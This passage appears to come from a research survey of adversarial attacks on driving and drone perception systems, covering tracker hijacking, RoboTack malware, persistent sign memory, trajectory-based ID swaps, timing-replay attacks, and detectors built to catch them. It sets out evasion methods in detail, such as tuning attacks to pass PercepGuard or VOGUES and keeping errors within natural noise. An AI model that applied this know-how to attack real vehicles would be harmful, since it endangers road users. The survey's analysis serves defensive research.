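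In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model of normal steering does better. They ran OpenPilot in a simulator and imitated a road patch by adding a 3% error to the curvature of its planned path. An LSTM predicted the normal steering and throttle from the last 0.2 seconds of data. The check kept a running sum of the differences between OpenPilot's output and this prediction, and handed control to the LSTM when the sum passed a threshold.

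Every simulated run ended in an accident when nothing intervened. These are the shares that each measure prevented:

| Measure | Road patch | False distance to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM check | 40% | 32.5% |
| Simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 48.3% | 40% |
| Driver and a fixed range for commands | 45.8% | 45% |
| Automatic emergency braking with its own sensor | 40.8% | 100% |

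The fixed range, which holds acceleration between −3.5 and 2 m/s², made little difference. The LSTM check did worse than the driver, although Chen and colleagues gave it unaltered sensor data, as if from a second, trustworthy set of sensors. Against false distances, it prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car left its lane in 66% of runs, compared with 17.5% without the check. The LSTM evidently steered too poorly to take over. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the check.

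The most encouraging result comes from rules that use a separate source of position. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), patches made the CARLA agent TCP aim to the left, but rules based on GPS kept the steering command normal. The car committed lane violations only after the researchers switched the rules off. A real car would need more precise positioning than ordinary GPS, because GPS errors often exceed 0.735 metres, which is enough to take a car out of a highway lane.

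## Attacks that exploit tracking and memory

The GPS rules that kept TCP in its lane worked because they used evidence other than the attacked images. A tracker's memory comes from those same images. An attacker who can control the errors can use this memory to make a short attack last longer, even though the memory absorbs brief errors and so looks like a defence.

### How far smoothing helps

A tracker's hit and miss thresholds, H and R, filter out most isolated errors. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, tested the limits of this filtering in CARLA with SORT and three trackers derived from it. They added faint changes to every camera image to make the detector report extra objects, and refined the changes slightly with each of 300 frames. False boxes were rare in the first frames, and tracking barely worsened.

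They scored the trackers with HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy):

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA measures how accurately a tracker finds objects, and AssA measures how consistently it keeps their identities. A tracker with a DetA of 50% and an AssA of 72% has a HOTA of 60%. If AssA falls to 36%, HOTA falls to 42%.

Once the attack had built up, smoothing no longer helped. Over the whole test, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLOv3 as the detector, and to 25–27% with YOLOv4. A single pattern added to all frames did less damage, partly because many of the false boxes had labels such as "bird" or "chair", which a system that tracks vehicles would discard.

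Few physical attackers can disturb every frame. But an attacker who can fool the detector only briefly may still be able to make the tracker prolong the error.

### Giving a track a false velocity

Jia and colleagues call their method tracker hijacking. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker computes a patch for the back of a car. The patch makes the detector lose the car's true box and report a similar box a little to one side.
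2. The attacker shifts the false box as far as possible while still keeping enough overlap for the tracker to match it to the car's track.
3. The tracker corrects the track's position and velocity towards the false box.
4. The attack stops and the true box returns, but the track has moved too far away to match it.

The track then continues alone at its false velocity until R frames have passed. The real car needs a new track, which takes H frames.

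The velocity changes because a Kalman filter uses the residual twice:

new position = predicted position + K₁ × residual
new velocity = old velocity + K₂ × residual

Suppose a car ahead keeps its distance, so its 100-pixel-wide box stays at position 0 with velocity 0. The tracker rejects matches with an IoU below 0.3. If an attack shifts the detected box 50 pixels to the right, its IoU with the predicted box is 0.33, so the tracker accepts the match.

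If the designers expect accurate detections, they might set K₁ = 0.75 and K₂ = 0.5. After one attacked frame, the track is at 37.5 pixels and moving right at 25 pixels per frame, so its next predicted position is 62.5. The gains K₁ = 0.36 and K₂ = 0.08 suit detections whose noise has a variance 100 times larger. The table shows both filters when the attacker keeps the false box at 50 pixels:

| Attacked frames so far | Accurate detections expected: next predicted position | IoU with the real car | Noisy detections expected: next predicted position | IoU with the real car |
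|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 0.23 (track lost) | 22.0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | – | – | 38.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | – | – | 49.7 | 0.34 |
| 4 | – | – | 57.0 | 0.27 (track lost) |

An attacker who moved the false box further right in each frame would need three frames against the second filter instead of four. Holding the false box at 50 pixels for too long would undo the attack. After a second, the filter would bring the velocity back to zero, and when the real car's box returned, it would match the track again.

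Jia and colleagues tested hijacking on 20 video clips from BDD100K, using YOLOv3 and a tracker with a Kalman filter. In half of the clips they tried to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other half they tried to make the car ahead appear to move out of it. They counted an attack as successful if the real car's box no longer matched any existing track after the attack.

On average, the attack had to fool the detector in two or three consecutive frames. With three attacked frames, it succeeded almost every time. An attack that only erased the car's box succeeded in at most 25% of cases unless it lasted for all R frames. Making parked cars appear to move into the road took fewer frames. Their boxes normally drift outwards as the attacked vehicle approaches, so a false inward movement leaves a larger gap between the track and the real car.

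The effect of the filter's noise setting was less predictable than in the example. A single frame was enough in 50% of cases at a setting of 0.1 but in only 30% at 0.01, even though the lower setting gives each detection more weight. If these rates cover all 20 clips, the difference is only four clips.

The harm depends on R and H, the same two settings that protect against brief errors. With R = 60 at 30 frames per second, a parked car that seems to pull out appears to stay in the road for up to two seconds, long enough to cause hard braking. With Apollo's R of 6, it would disappear after 0.2 seconds. A car ahead that seems to leave the lane is missing only until its new track is accepted, which takes 0.2 seconds at H = 6. At 30 mph the vehicle covers less than 3 metres in that time, so this version of the attack seems less likely to cause a crash on its own. Jia and colleagues altered recorded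 video and did not simulate the driving that would follow.

### When tracking amplifies an error

In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues grade attacks by precision, meaning how well the attacker controls the error, and by continuity, meaning how reliably the error recurs from frame to frame. Under their general rules, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames has medium continuity at best, but tracking can raise this to high because the track persists through the frames where the attack fails.

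This amplification does not always occur. An error must affect several frames and change over time to corrupt a track. It must be present in every frame to corrupt the prediction of where an object will go next, so an intermittent attack works only if the tracker first fills the gaps between affected frames. Attackers also cannot control conditions such as lighting, which limits their precision, and an error in a random direction does not give the track a false velocity they can use.

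The rules are expert judgements rather than measurements. Two researchers graded each attack separately and then settled their differences. Still, the rules fit Jia and colleagues' results, in which hijacking usually took more than one frame and the false box had to be in the right place. Software that edits the camera's images can meet these conditions, but stickers often can't.

### RoboTack: hiding within the detector's normal errors

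Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) built malware called RoboTack, described in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*. They assume that the attacker knows the driving system's source code and can alter images on the link between the camera and the computer, which makes this attacker much stronger than one with a printed patch. RoboTack can't change the steering or braking commands, so it has to cause a crash through perception alone.

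The attack has three parts. A set of rules picks the nearest vehicle or pedestrian and chooses whether it should appear to enter the lane, leave it, or disappear. A small neural network predicts how much safety margin the self-driving vehicle would have left after k attacked frames, and starts the attack when the predicted margin is small enough. The third part changes pixels to shift the object's bounding box, using a method adapted from Jia and colleagues.

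To find out what normal errors look like, the researchers drove manually for ten minutes through a simulated San Francisco and compared YOLOv3's boxes with the true ones. They measured two quantities:

- The number of consecutive frames in which the detector missed an object or placed its box badly (an IoU below 0.6). These runs followed an exponential distribution, in which short runs are common and long ones rare.
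- The distance between the centres of the detected and true boxes, relative to the box's size. These errors followed a normal distribution.

RoboTack shifts a box by at most one standard deviation from the average error in any frame, and keeps the whole attack within the 99th percentile of the natural runs. Because the shifts are so small, it generally needed 4 to 20 frames to move the track, and then held the object on its false path for the rest of the attack.

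The researchers tested it on Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, with cameras running at 15 frames per second. They counted a run as a crash if the safety margin fell below 4 metres, because the simulator stops at shorter distances.

| Real situation and false movement | Median attacked frames | Emergency braking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead seems to vanish | 48 | 53.5% | 31.7% |
| Car ahead seems to leave the lane | 65 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
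| Crossing pedestrian seems to vanish | 14 | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| Crossing pedestrian seems to leave the road | 32 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Parked car seems to enter the lane | 48 | 94.6% | – |
| Pedestrian beside the lane seems to enter it | 24 | 78.5% | – |
| Random object, movement and timing | 15 to 85 (range) | 2.3% | 0% |

RoboTack's attacks on pedestrians caused crashes in 83% of runs and its attacks on vehicles in 22%, excluding the false movements into the lane. The paper's summary gives 84.1% and 31.7%, the highest rates for a single situation. Apollo had accurate lidar data throughout, but its lidar detector missed pedestrians at distances where it detected vehicles. When camera and lidar disagreed, Apollo took longer to add the pedestrian to its model of the scene, so RoboTack needed fewer frames.

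Most of RoboTack's effect came from its timing. When it attacked the same kinds of objects at random moments, emergency braking fell from 75.2% of runs to 27.0%, and crashes fell from 52.6% to 5.1%.

The claim that RoboTack looks like noise has weaker support. Jha and colleagues inferred it from the two distributions and report no test against a working attack detector. Each shift is normal in size, but they all point the same way. Ten shifts of one standard deviation add up to ten standard deviations, whereas ten independent random errors of that size would typically add up to about three. A check that sums signed errors could therefore distinguish the attack from noise, although real object detection errors also persist between frames, which would make the difference smaller.

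### Sign memory in commercial cars

Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how long commercial cars store a detected sign. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every trial, and the fourth never did. The test signs stood on the roof of a parking structure, so the cars could not have taken them from a map.

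Their estimate of an attack's chances against such memory, which multiplies success rates over successive stretches of road, also covers appearing attacks. Let fᵢ be the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch i of n. If d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to store a sign, each stretch contains k = d/(nvt) opportunities to store it:

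chance of hiding a sign = Πᵢ fᵢᵏ
chance of creating a false sign = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)ᵏ

If an attack works half the time and the car has five opportunities to detect a sign, the chance of hiding a real sign every time is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while the chance of creating a fake one at least once is about 97%.

The project behind the sticker attack, which had an estimated 45.1% chance of hiding a sign from YOLO v3, also designed a poster to create false stop signs. Per frame, the sticker worked about three times as often as the poster, but with memory included, the poster did better, with an estimated 87.6% chance of creating a sign. Against models that the attacker did not know, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for creating one. Improving an appearing attack may therefore achieve little. One refinement raised the success rate per frame by 22 percentage points, but the estimated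 chance of creating a sign only rose from 98.2% to 100%.

Wang and colleagues calculated the results for appearing attacks but did not test the attacks on the four cars. They averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, and for the shortest times the formulas treat every frame as a separate chance.

Tests of hiding attacks on real cars don't clearly show that memory made the attacks fail. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition. The only car that missed the stop sign had memory, and it did so in all three runs under each of two attacks. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered more. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph for safety, which gave the cars over 20 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres. At 30 mph they would have had less than four seconds, so hiding a sign may be easier on a real road.

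Memory also changes what a defence has to do. A defence against a hiding attack only needs to restore the correct detection once, for long enough that the car stores the sign, but a defence against an appearing attack has to block the false sign every time the car could store it. For attacks that change a sign's class, the result depends on whether a later detection replaces an earlier one, which the study did not test.

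### Taking over another pedestrian's track

Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, criticise earlier hijacking attacks as impractical, partly because one patch has to erase a bounding box and create another at the same time. In their own attack, AdvTraj, a pedestrian or driver makes the tracker swap two identities by moving in a certain way, without altering the images.

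The swap is possible because the tracker minimises the total mismatch, here 1 − IoU, over all pairs. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes 30 pixels wide. The attacker has been walking fast, so the tracker predicts position 109, but the attacker stops at 100. The tracker predicts 100 for the target, who is at 102. Swapping the two pedestrians' identities then gives a lower total mismatch than matching them correctly.

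| Detected box | Mismatch with the attacker's track (predicted at 109) | Mismatch with the target's track (predicted at 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, at 100 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Target, at 102 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The correct pairing has a total mismatch of 0.59 and the swapped pairing has 0.38, so the tracker chooses the swapped pairing. For this to happen, the attacker has to end up where the tracker predicts the target will be, and the attacker's own predicted position has to be close to the target's actual position. The 2-pixel error in the target's predicted position is also necessary, because with a perfect prediction the correct pairing could never have the higher total.

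AdvTraj computes the attacker's best next step in every frame, limited to a realistic walking speed. From the resulting paths, the researchers derived two manoeuvres that a person can perform without a computer. In "Go-and-Stop", the attacker catches up with the target from behind and brakes suddenly. In "Stop-and-Go", the attacker waits ahead of the target and accelerates as the target passes.

In the CARLA simulator, the computed paths swapped identities in 100% of runs against SORT and in up to 93% against five newer trackers that the attacker had not optimised against. The scenes included pedestrians crossing in front of a stopped vehicle and walking alongside one moving at 20 km/h. The simulator supplied perfect bounding boxes, so detection errors did not affect these results. When people performed the two manoeuvres in front of a real camera, up to 45% of attempts succeeded, even though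 success required only one of the two identities to move to the other person.

If the track of a pedestrian walking beside the road takes on part of another person's history, the driving system may wrongly predict that the pedestrian will enter the vehicle's lane. A check like PercepGuard would probably miss this, since both objects are real people who move like people. Such identity switches also happen when pedestrians cross paths without any attack, so a switch alone is poor evidence of one.

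### Corrupting a learned memory

Instead of a Kalman filter, some newer trackers use a neural network that keeps a "query" for each tracked object. The query is a list of numbers that encodes the object's appearance and movement, and the network updates it with every frame. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed two attacks on this memory. Both attacks change pixels by at most 8 grey levels out of 255.

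Query flooding exploits the fixed number of queries the network can carry forward. The attack creates false objects with high confidence and makes their queries resemble those of real tracked objects, so the false queries displace the real ones. Memory corruption changes the queries of real objects without adding false ones. It makes each query as different as possible from the object's query in the previous frame and shrinks its values towards zero, so the network can't recognise the object again.

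The researchers tested five trackers on videos of pedestrians. These are the HOTA scores, in percent, on MOT20, a set of very crowded scenes. The table also includes Jia and colleagues' hijacking and Daedalus, an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes:

| Tracker | No attack | Hijacking | Daedalus | Query flooding | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 55.1 | 43.6 | 42.1 | 42.6 | 40.4 |
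| MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 56.7 |
| MeMOTR | 69.6 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 57.7 | 37.7 |
| Samba | 62.5 | 54.7 | 59.9 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| CO-MOT | 64.3 | 57.7 | 33.5 | 33.4 | 49.3 |

The largest losses are about 30 points, but not all of them come from attacking the memory. Daedalus damaged MOTRv2 and CO-MOT just as badly as query flooding did, so a flood of false objects was enough to cause that damage. The clearest evidence for a weakness in the memory comes from MeMOTR, which keeps a long-term record of each object. Memory corruption lowered its score 25 points more than Daedalus did, and its identity switches rose more than tenfold.

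The damage can also outlast the attack. In one example, Bouzidi and colleagues attacked a single frame with query flooding, and MeMOTR dropped every track. It did not start new ones until 15 frames later, even though the frames in between were clean. At 30 frames per second, that would be half a second without any tracked objects.

Simulated sensor attacks that blurred the image or put coloured stripes across it for three frames lowered HOTA on MOT20 by 5 to 19 points. The tests did not include real hardware or driving scenes. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the tracker, and computing the pixel changes took about three seconds per frame on a high-end graphics card, which is too slow to do live.

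### Detectors that take several frames

A detector can also use past frames directly. Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, attacked a network that finds objects in the current frame from four images taken half a second apart. On nuScenes, one printed-style patch covering about 1% of each image reduced the network's average precision for cars (a score that combines missed and false detections) from 73.2% to 6.2%.

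In tests on the KITTI driving dataset, adding noise of at most 10 grey levels to all four input images cut average precision from 74.8% to 2.1%. Adding it to the oldest image alone cut precision only to 58.5%. Among attacks on only some of the images, those on the frames just before the current one worked best, and altering only the current frame was much less effective. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control the whole history, but an attack on the current frame alone leaves the network with useful evidence from earlier frames.

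Networks with four input images were more accurate and more robust to attack than those with two or three. Training on attacked images helped much more than adding input images. On nuScenes, a network trained this way still scored 61.9% with a newly computed patch in view, and it lost no accuracy on clean images. This training protected only against patterns designed to work on any image, and noise computed for one particular sequence still suppressed every detection.

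## Attacks built to stay consistent over time

The attacks on tracking and memory had to overcome a tracker's smoothing, but almost none of them were tested against a check designed to raise an alarm. An attacker who expects such a check can aim for an error that it would accept. *FlyTrap* tested this approach against PercepGuard, VOGUES and VisionGuard. Its target is a camera drone that follows a person, so the results don't apply directly to cars.

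### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

The drone uses a single-object tracker. The operator selects a person, and the tracker stores an image of that person as a template. In each later frame, a neural network finds the region that best matches the template and outputs one box with a confidence score. The drone turns to keep the box centred and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size, which normally keeps the distance to the person constant.

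The person being followed opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the tracker output a smaller box inside the umbrella, so the drone moves closer, as if the person had moved away. If the box is half as tall as it should be, the drone stops at about half the original distance. The person, who may be defending themselves against a stalker, can then catch it with a net or hit it. Like the Dirty Road Patch, the pattern has to keep working as the movement it causes changes the camera's view.

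To evade a check, the attacker adds a term for the check's own criterion to the goal, as in the adaptive attacks on PercepGuard and VOGUES. That term differs from check to check:

- PercepGuard judges an object by its boxes, so the false box has to keep the proportions of a standing person.
- VOGUES compares the tracker with other networks, so the object detector and the pose estimator also have to find a person in the same place, in a pose that stays steady.
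- VisionGuard forecasts the vehicle's own motion, so the box has to shrink gradually enough for the drone to approach smoothly.

### Alarm rates for the three checks

The researchers attacked four trackers: MixFormer, a recent design, and three versions of the older SiamRPN. For PercepGuard and VOGUES, they rendered the patterns digitally onto umbrellas in recorded video. These are the average alarm rates:

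| Check | Ordinary tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Attack that ignores the check | Attack designed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The researchers ran PercepGuard's released LSTM on the last ten boxes and counted an alarm whenever it chose any class except "pedestrian". The rates are probably per ten-frame window, so a long attack would have several chances to trigger an alarm.

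The 2.8% is a serious result, but PercepGuard is designed to catch wrong labels. Here the tracked object is correctly labeled as a person, and only the size of its box is wrong. PercepGuard can detect the attack only when the false box has an unlikely shape or movement for a pedestrian. Once the attacker corrects the shape, the movement also fits, because a person is holding the umbrella. It is harder to make a car pass for a pedestrian.

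The test also left out the vehicle's own speed, an input that had made PercepGuard much more robust in simulation. Speed might not help much here, though, because a box that stays the same size while the drone flies forward at 1.4 m/s is consistent with a person walking away at 1.4 m/s. At that pace, the drone would get from 12 metres to within arm's length in about eight seconds, and nothing in the boxes or the speed would look wrong.

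The VOGUES result is much less clear. The attack's alarm rate of 52.4% is 14 times the rate in ordinary tracking, which is hardly evasion in the usual sense. The researchers compare it with the 66.3% rate for an ordinary umbrella and argue that a useful check has to tolerate umbrellas. The comparison is fair for an umbrella pointed at the camera, which hides the body parts that the pose estimator detects. But a car's camera would usually see a pedestrian's legs below the umbrella, so the alarm rate for ordinary umbrellas on a street could be far lower, and the attack might stand out more.

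Alarm rates also varied between trackers. The evasive attack raised alarms 32.4% of the time with MixFormer but 77.9% with one version of SiamRPN, slightly more than an ordinary umbrella did. The researchers attribute the remaining alarms to the difficulty of fooling the object detector in every frame and video. This supports the idea behind VOGUES that each additional model makes an attack harder.

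They also had to rebuild part of VOGUES. Its LSTM was not public, so they trained their own on body poses from UCF-101, a dataset of human activity clips. Instead of matching all objects one to one, they compared the tracker's single box with the detection that overlaps it most. Muller and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.78% for the original VOGUES. Evading it takes strong perturbations, which a printed umbrella allows because every pixel on its surface can be replaced.

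The researchers trained VisionGuard's forecasting model on only one benign flight of a simulated drone, then tested it on just two more, one benign and one attacked, each about 13 seconds long. The attacked flight raised no alarm at any threshold they tried, including those at which the benign flight did. But they produced the flights by sending the drone target positions 20 times a second, apparently without running a tracker on images. The test therefore shows that VisionGuard accepts a smooth approach, which follows from its design, but not whether a real umbrella would produce an approach that smooth.

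### What evasion costs the attacker

The researchers measured the attack's strength by the share of frames in which the false box was small enough, lay inside the umbrella and had enough confidence, averaged over many thresholds. Adding the evasion terms changed the score as follows:

| Tracker | No evasion | Evading PercepGuard | Evading VOGUES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 78.7% | 76.8% | 69.4% |
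| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 35.6% | 51.1% | 41.4% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 50.8% | 53.5% | 40.6% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 49.1% | 47.6% | 40.5% |

The largest loss is 10.2 points, and three of the eight scores went up. An extra constraint can't improve the best possible attack, so the original attacks must have been some way from optimal. Differences of ten points or so may therefore reflect how well the optimiser happened to do. This makes it hard to tell from the table how much evasion weakens the attacks, though it evidently doesn't weaken them enough to make them impractical.

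Man and colleagues had argued that evasion on the road is expensive, and found that an attacker struggles to keep the boxes stable there. The umbrella weakens the argument about cost, because its designers ordered the physical umbrellas from an online printing service and a single fixed pattern was enough in the digital tests. The back of a lorry would offer a similar surface on a road.

The argument about stability still stands, because the researchers did not run any of the checks on footage of a printed evasive umbrella. They carried a drone towards the umbrella by hand and measured how close the tracker would have brought it. They also flew three commercial drones, ten times each. One umbrella brought a DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 9 metres in 60% of flights, and caused crashes in 60% of flights with a DJI Neo and 80% with a HoverAir X1. That umbrella had a pattern that looked like a standing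 person and no evasion terms. The others they made did not work on these drones. Patterns tuned more closely to one tracker transferred worse to others, with an average score of 4.0% against 13.1% for the simpler designs, so an attacker probably needs detailed knowledge of the target to control the box precisely.

Several other features of the drone setting favour the attacker:

- A single-object tracker is smooth by nature, since it always looks for the same person. Many cars run a detector on every frame, and its flicker is what VisionGuard was designed to notice.
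- The attacker can keep the umbrella pointed at a slow drone. A car at 30 mph covers 20 metres, the typical range of these drones, in 1.5 seconds, and its view of a roadside pattern changes throughout.
- The tests of evasion used the same people and places as the training videos. When both were new, the strength of the attack without evasion fell from 53.6% to 34.0%.
- Many automated cars also have radar or lidar, which would measure the true distance to the person.

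The case against PercepGuard is the strongest of the three. Without speed data, PercepGuard probably can't be relied on against an attacker who knows the models, controls most of the surface inside the bounding box and doesn't need to change the label.

### Patches that persist without trying

The umbrella's designers worked to make its effect consistent over time. Fernandez and colleagues did not optimise their patches to pass any check, but the patches still affected vision-language driving models for an average of six to eight frames in a row. That is longer than the window of a vote over three to five frames, though they did not test the patches against such a vote.

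A calculation supports their view that majority voting would fail. The models gave the unsafe answer in 4% to 6% of frames without a patch and in about 75% with one. At the 75% rate, a majority vote over five independent frames would give the unsafe answer 90% of the time. Voting suppresses rare errors but amplifies errors that occur in most frames. A stricter rule could allow the unsafe action only when all five frames agree on it. With a patch, that would still happen 24% of the time if the frames were independent, and more often in practice because the failures cluster. The rule would also delay normal decisions until the frames agreed.

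The tests are only moderately realistic. Both scenarios come from the CARLA simulator. In one, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and the patch is on a bus shelter's advertising panel. In the other, a car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning towards the barrier. The patches come into view at about 30 and 80 metres respectively, so at constant speed the car passes them within 3.6 seconds. With frames half a second apart, that allows seven or eight frames, but the paper gives 8 to 12. The exact duration of the failures is therefore uncertain, although they evidently covered most of the approach. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe action in its text, and the paper reports no collisions.

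A monitor that compares a model's description of the scene with its recommended action might catch some of these failures. At the crosswalk, the model LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames and recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%. These shares add up to 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of the frames. The true overlap may be lower, because the researchers searched for keywords and would have counted a phrase such as "no pedestrians" as a mention.

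### An attack that breaks coherence

Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, took the opposite approach and attacked the coherence between frames. Their method first changes pixels on the objects in selected frames of a recorded clip. A second stage then changes the moving regions so that neighbouring frames look unrelated to a video encoder. They computed the changes on other models and tested whether they also affected three vision-language models:

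| Model | BDD100K: objects only | BDD100K: both stages | nuScenes: objects only | nuScenes: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71% | 57.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

On BDD100K, adding the second stage barely changed the attack's effect on Dolphins, the only one of the three models trained for driving. The gains on the other two may come partly from stronger changes to the image, since the second stage lowered the similarity between the original and altered frames from 0.93 to 0.82 on BDD100K.

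The measure of success is also weak. An attack counted as successful if fewer than half of the different words in the model's descriptions of the original and altered clips appeared in both. "The car slows down for a red light" and "the vehicle is braking at a red traffic light" mean the same thing, but they share only four of thirteen different words, an overlap of 0.31, so this pair would count as a successful attack. Bin Jahlan and colleagues compared one answer for the original clip with one for the altered clip, and did not report how often a harmless change would have the same effect. They did not test driving decisions.

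They also did not test a detector, but an attack that makes neighbouring frames disagree should be the easiest kind for temporal checks to find. The attacker would also need direct access to the video, since the changes are specific to each clip.

### Genuine data at the wrong time

Attackers can replay a real scene instead of fabricating a consistent one. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) introduced DejaVu, an attack that leaves every image and lidar scan unaltered but makes the vehicle use some of them late.

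Cameras and lidar record at different moments, so the software pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, within a tolerance such as 0.1 seconds. It does not check whether the contents match. An attacker inside the vehicle's network can disturb the shared clock, falsify timestamps, or resend old data as new, causing the software to combine a current image with an old scan.

The researchers delayed recorded data by one frame and measured how well two detectors that combine camera and lidar found cars (average precision, out of 100):

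| Sensor delayed by one frame | MVXNet on KITTI | BEVFusion on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | almost unchanged | about 82 |
| Lidar | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | about as low as lidar alone | 9.6 |

These falls probably overstate how much the detectors missed. On KITTI, average precision counts a car as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. If a car 4 metres long has moved forward 1 metre since the delayed scan, a box in its old position has an overlap (IoU) of 0.6 with the true one, and a test that requires 0.7 would score it as a complete miss. The nuScenes benchmark instead limits the distance between the boxes' centres and averages the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, so a displaced box can fail the stricter limits and pass the others. An error of 1 metre still matters when a vehicle is about to cross the self-driving car's path.

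Tracking behaved differently. On KITTI, delaying only the camera by three frames cut a standard tracking score for cars by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames cut it by only 1.4%, while giving them different random delays cut it by 60.5%. The tracker evidently performs worse when its inputs are out of sync than when they are equally delayed. At KITTI's ten frames per second, five frames are half a second, in which a vehicle at 30 mph moves almost 7 metres.

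Shahriar and colleagues also replayed old lidar data to Autoware in a simulator. In one run the vehicle failed to notice an oncoming truck and hit it, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations. The simulated vehicle's only camera was for traffic lights, so it could not use camera images to find the truck. The researchers did not test a real vehicle, and they acknowledge that the attacker needs network access and detailed knowledge of the system. Man and colleagues excluded attackers with this kind of access.

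Shahriar and colleagues argue that PercepGuard would miss replayed data because the tracks remain plausible, and that PhyScout would miss small timing errors that create no obvious conflict between sensors. They tested neither claim, but the reasoning is sound for a short, steady delay. The car in the earlier example has a box 100 pixels wide that drifts right by 4 pixels per frame. If the system receives one frame twice, the box stands still once and then continues as before, 4 pixels behind its true position. The repeated box has an IoU of 0.92 with the predicted box, so the residual is 0.08, which is below the example's allowance of 0.1, and the running sum stays at zero.

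### Checking whether the sensors agree in time

*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, proposes a defence called AION. It trains a network to turn images and lidar scans into lists of numbers that are similar when the two come from the same moment. AION then works in three steps:

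1. It compares each of the last three images with each of the last three scans, which gives a table of nine similarities.
2. Dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences that may run at different speeds, finds the path through the table with the highest total similarity.
3. If the sensors are in step, the path follows the diagonal and the total is close to 3. A lower total counts as evidence of an attack.

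This takes about 3 milliseconds per frame. The submission tests seven patterns of delay, three of which appear here with their AUC values:

| Pattern of delay | Dataset | Camera only | Lidar only | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | KITTI | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Gradual drift | nuScenes | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Frames in reverse order | KITTI | 94% | 94% | 52% |
| Frames in reverse order | nuScenes | 96% | 96% | 51% |
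| Frozen frame | KITTI | 97% | 97% | 13% |
| Frozen frame | nuScenes | 98% | 98% | 10% |

When both sensors drift, they drift by different amounts, so AION still finds a mismatch. But when both freeze on the same moment, every image matches every scan. An AUC of 10% means the attacked data almost always looked more normal than the benign data. The defender can't just reverse the rule, because a car waiting at a red light with nothing moving around it produces the same pattern. The submission gives an average AUC of 92% for attacks on both sensors, but that excludes the frozen and reversed patterns. The average across all seven patterns is 75%.

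Delaying both sensors equally may be difficult. When Shahriar and colleagues disturbed the shared clock on a test bench of four small computers, the camera and lidar nodes recovered at different speeds, which created a mismatch. An attacker who replays old data from both sensors could control the delays more precisely.

Their own detector also compares camera and lidar data over three frames. Its AUC was 97% to 99% for constant delays and 88% to 92% for random ones. Both groups suggest adding motion sensors. If the speedometer reads 30 mph while the camera and lidar show a still scene, something is wrong. An equal delay in both sensors would show up when the car brakes or turns, because the scene would respond late. On a straight road at constant speed, this comparison would reveal little. Neither group tested this comparison.

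## False alarms in ordinary driving

AION can't distinguish two frozen sensors from a car waiting at a red light, because both produce unusually consistent data. Most checks instead react to inconsistency, which perception software often produces even when there is no attack.

### Flicker and identity switches

Detectors miss real objects more often than they report objects that aren't there, as *Failing to Learn* (2017) observed of the best detectors of its time. The most common natural error therefore looks like a brief hiding attack.

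The tracker can lengthen a gap in detection. *Albireo* (2026), which describes software for running video detectors on small computers, explains that when a shadow, blur or partly blocked view makes the detector lose an object for one frame, SORT's default settings leave the object out of the output for three. The software avoids this by keeping an established object through up to two consecutive misses if its last detection had a confidence of at least 0.5.

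Tracking benchmarks also count identity switches. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) reports them for BDD100K's 200 validation videos, which total 2.2 hours, and *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) reports them for 50 minutes of nuScenes.

| Dataset | Tracker | Identity switches | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | QDTrack | 6,262 | 2,800 |
| BDD100K | ByteTrack | 9,140 | 4,100 |
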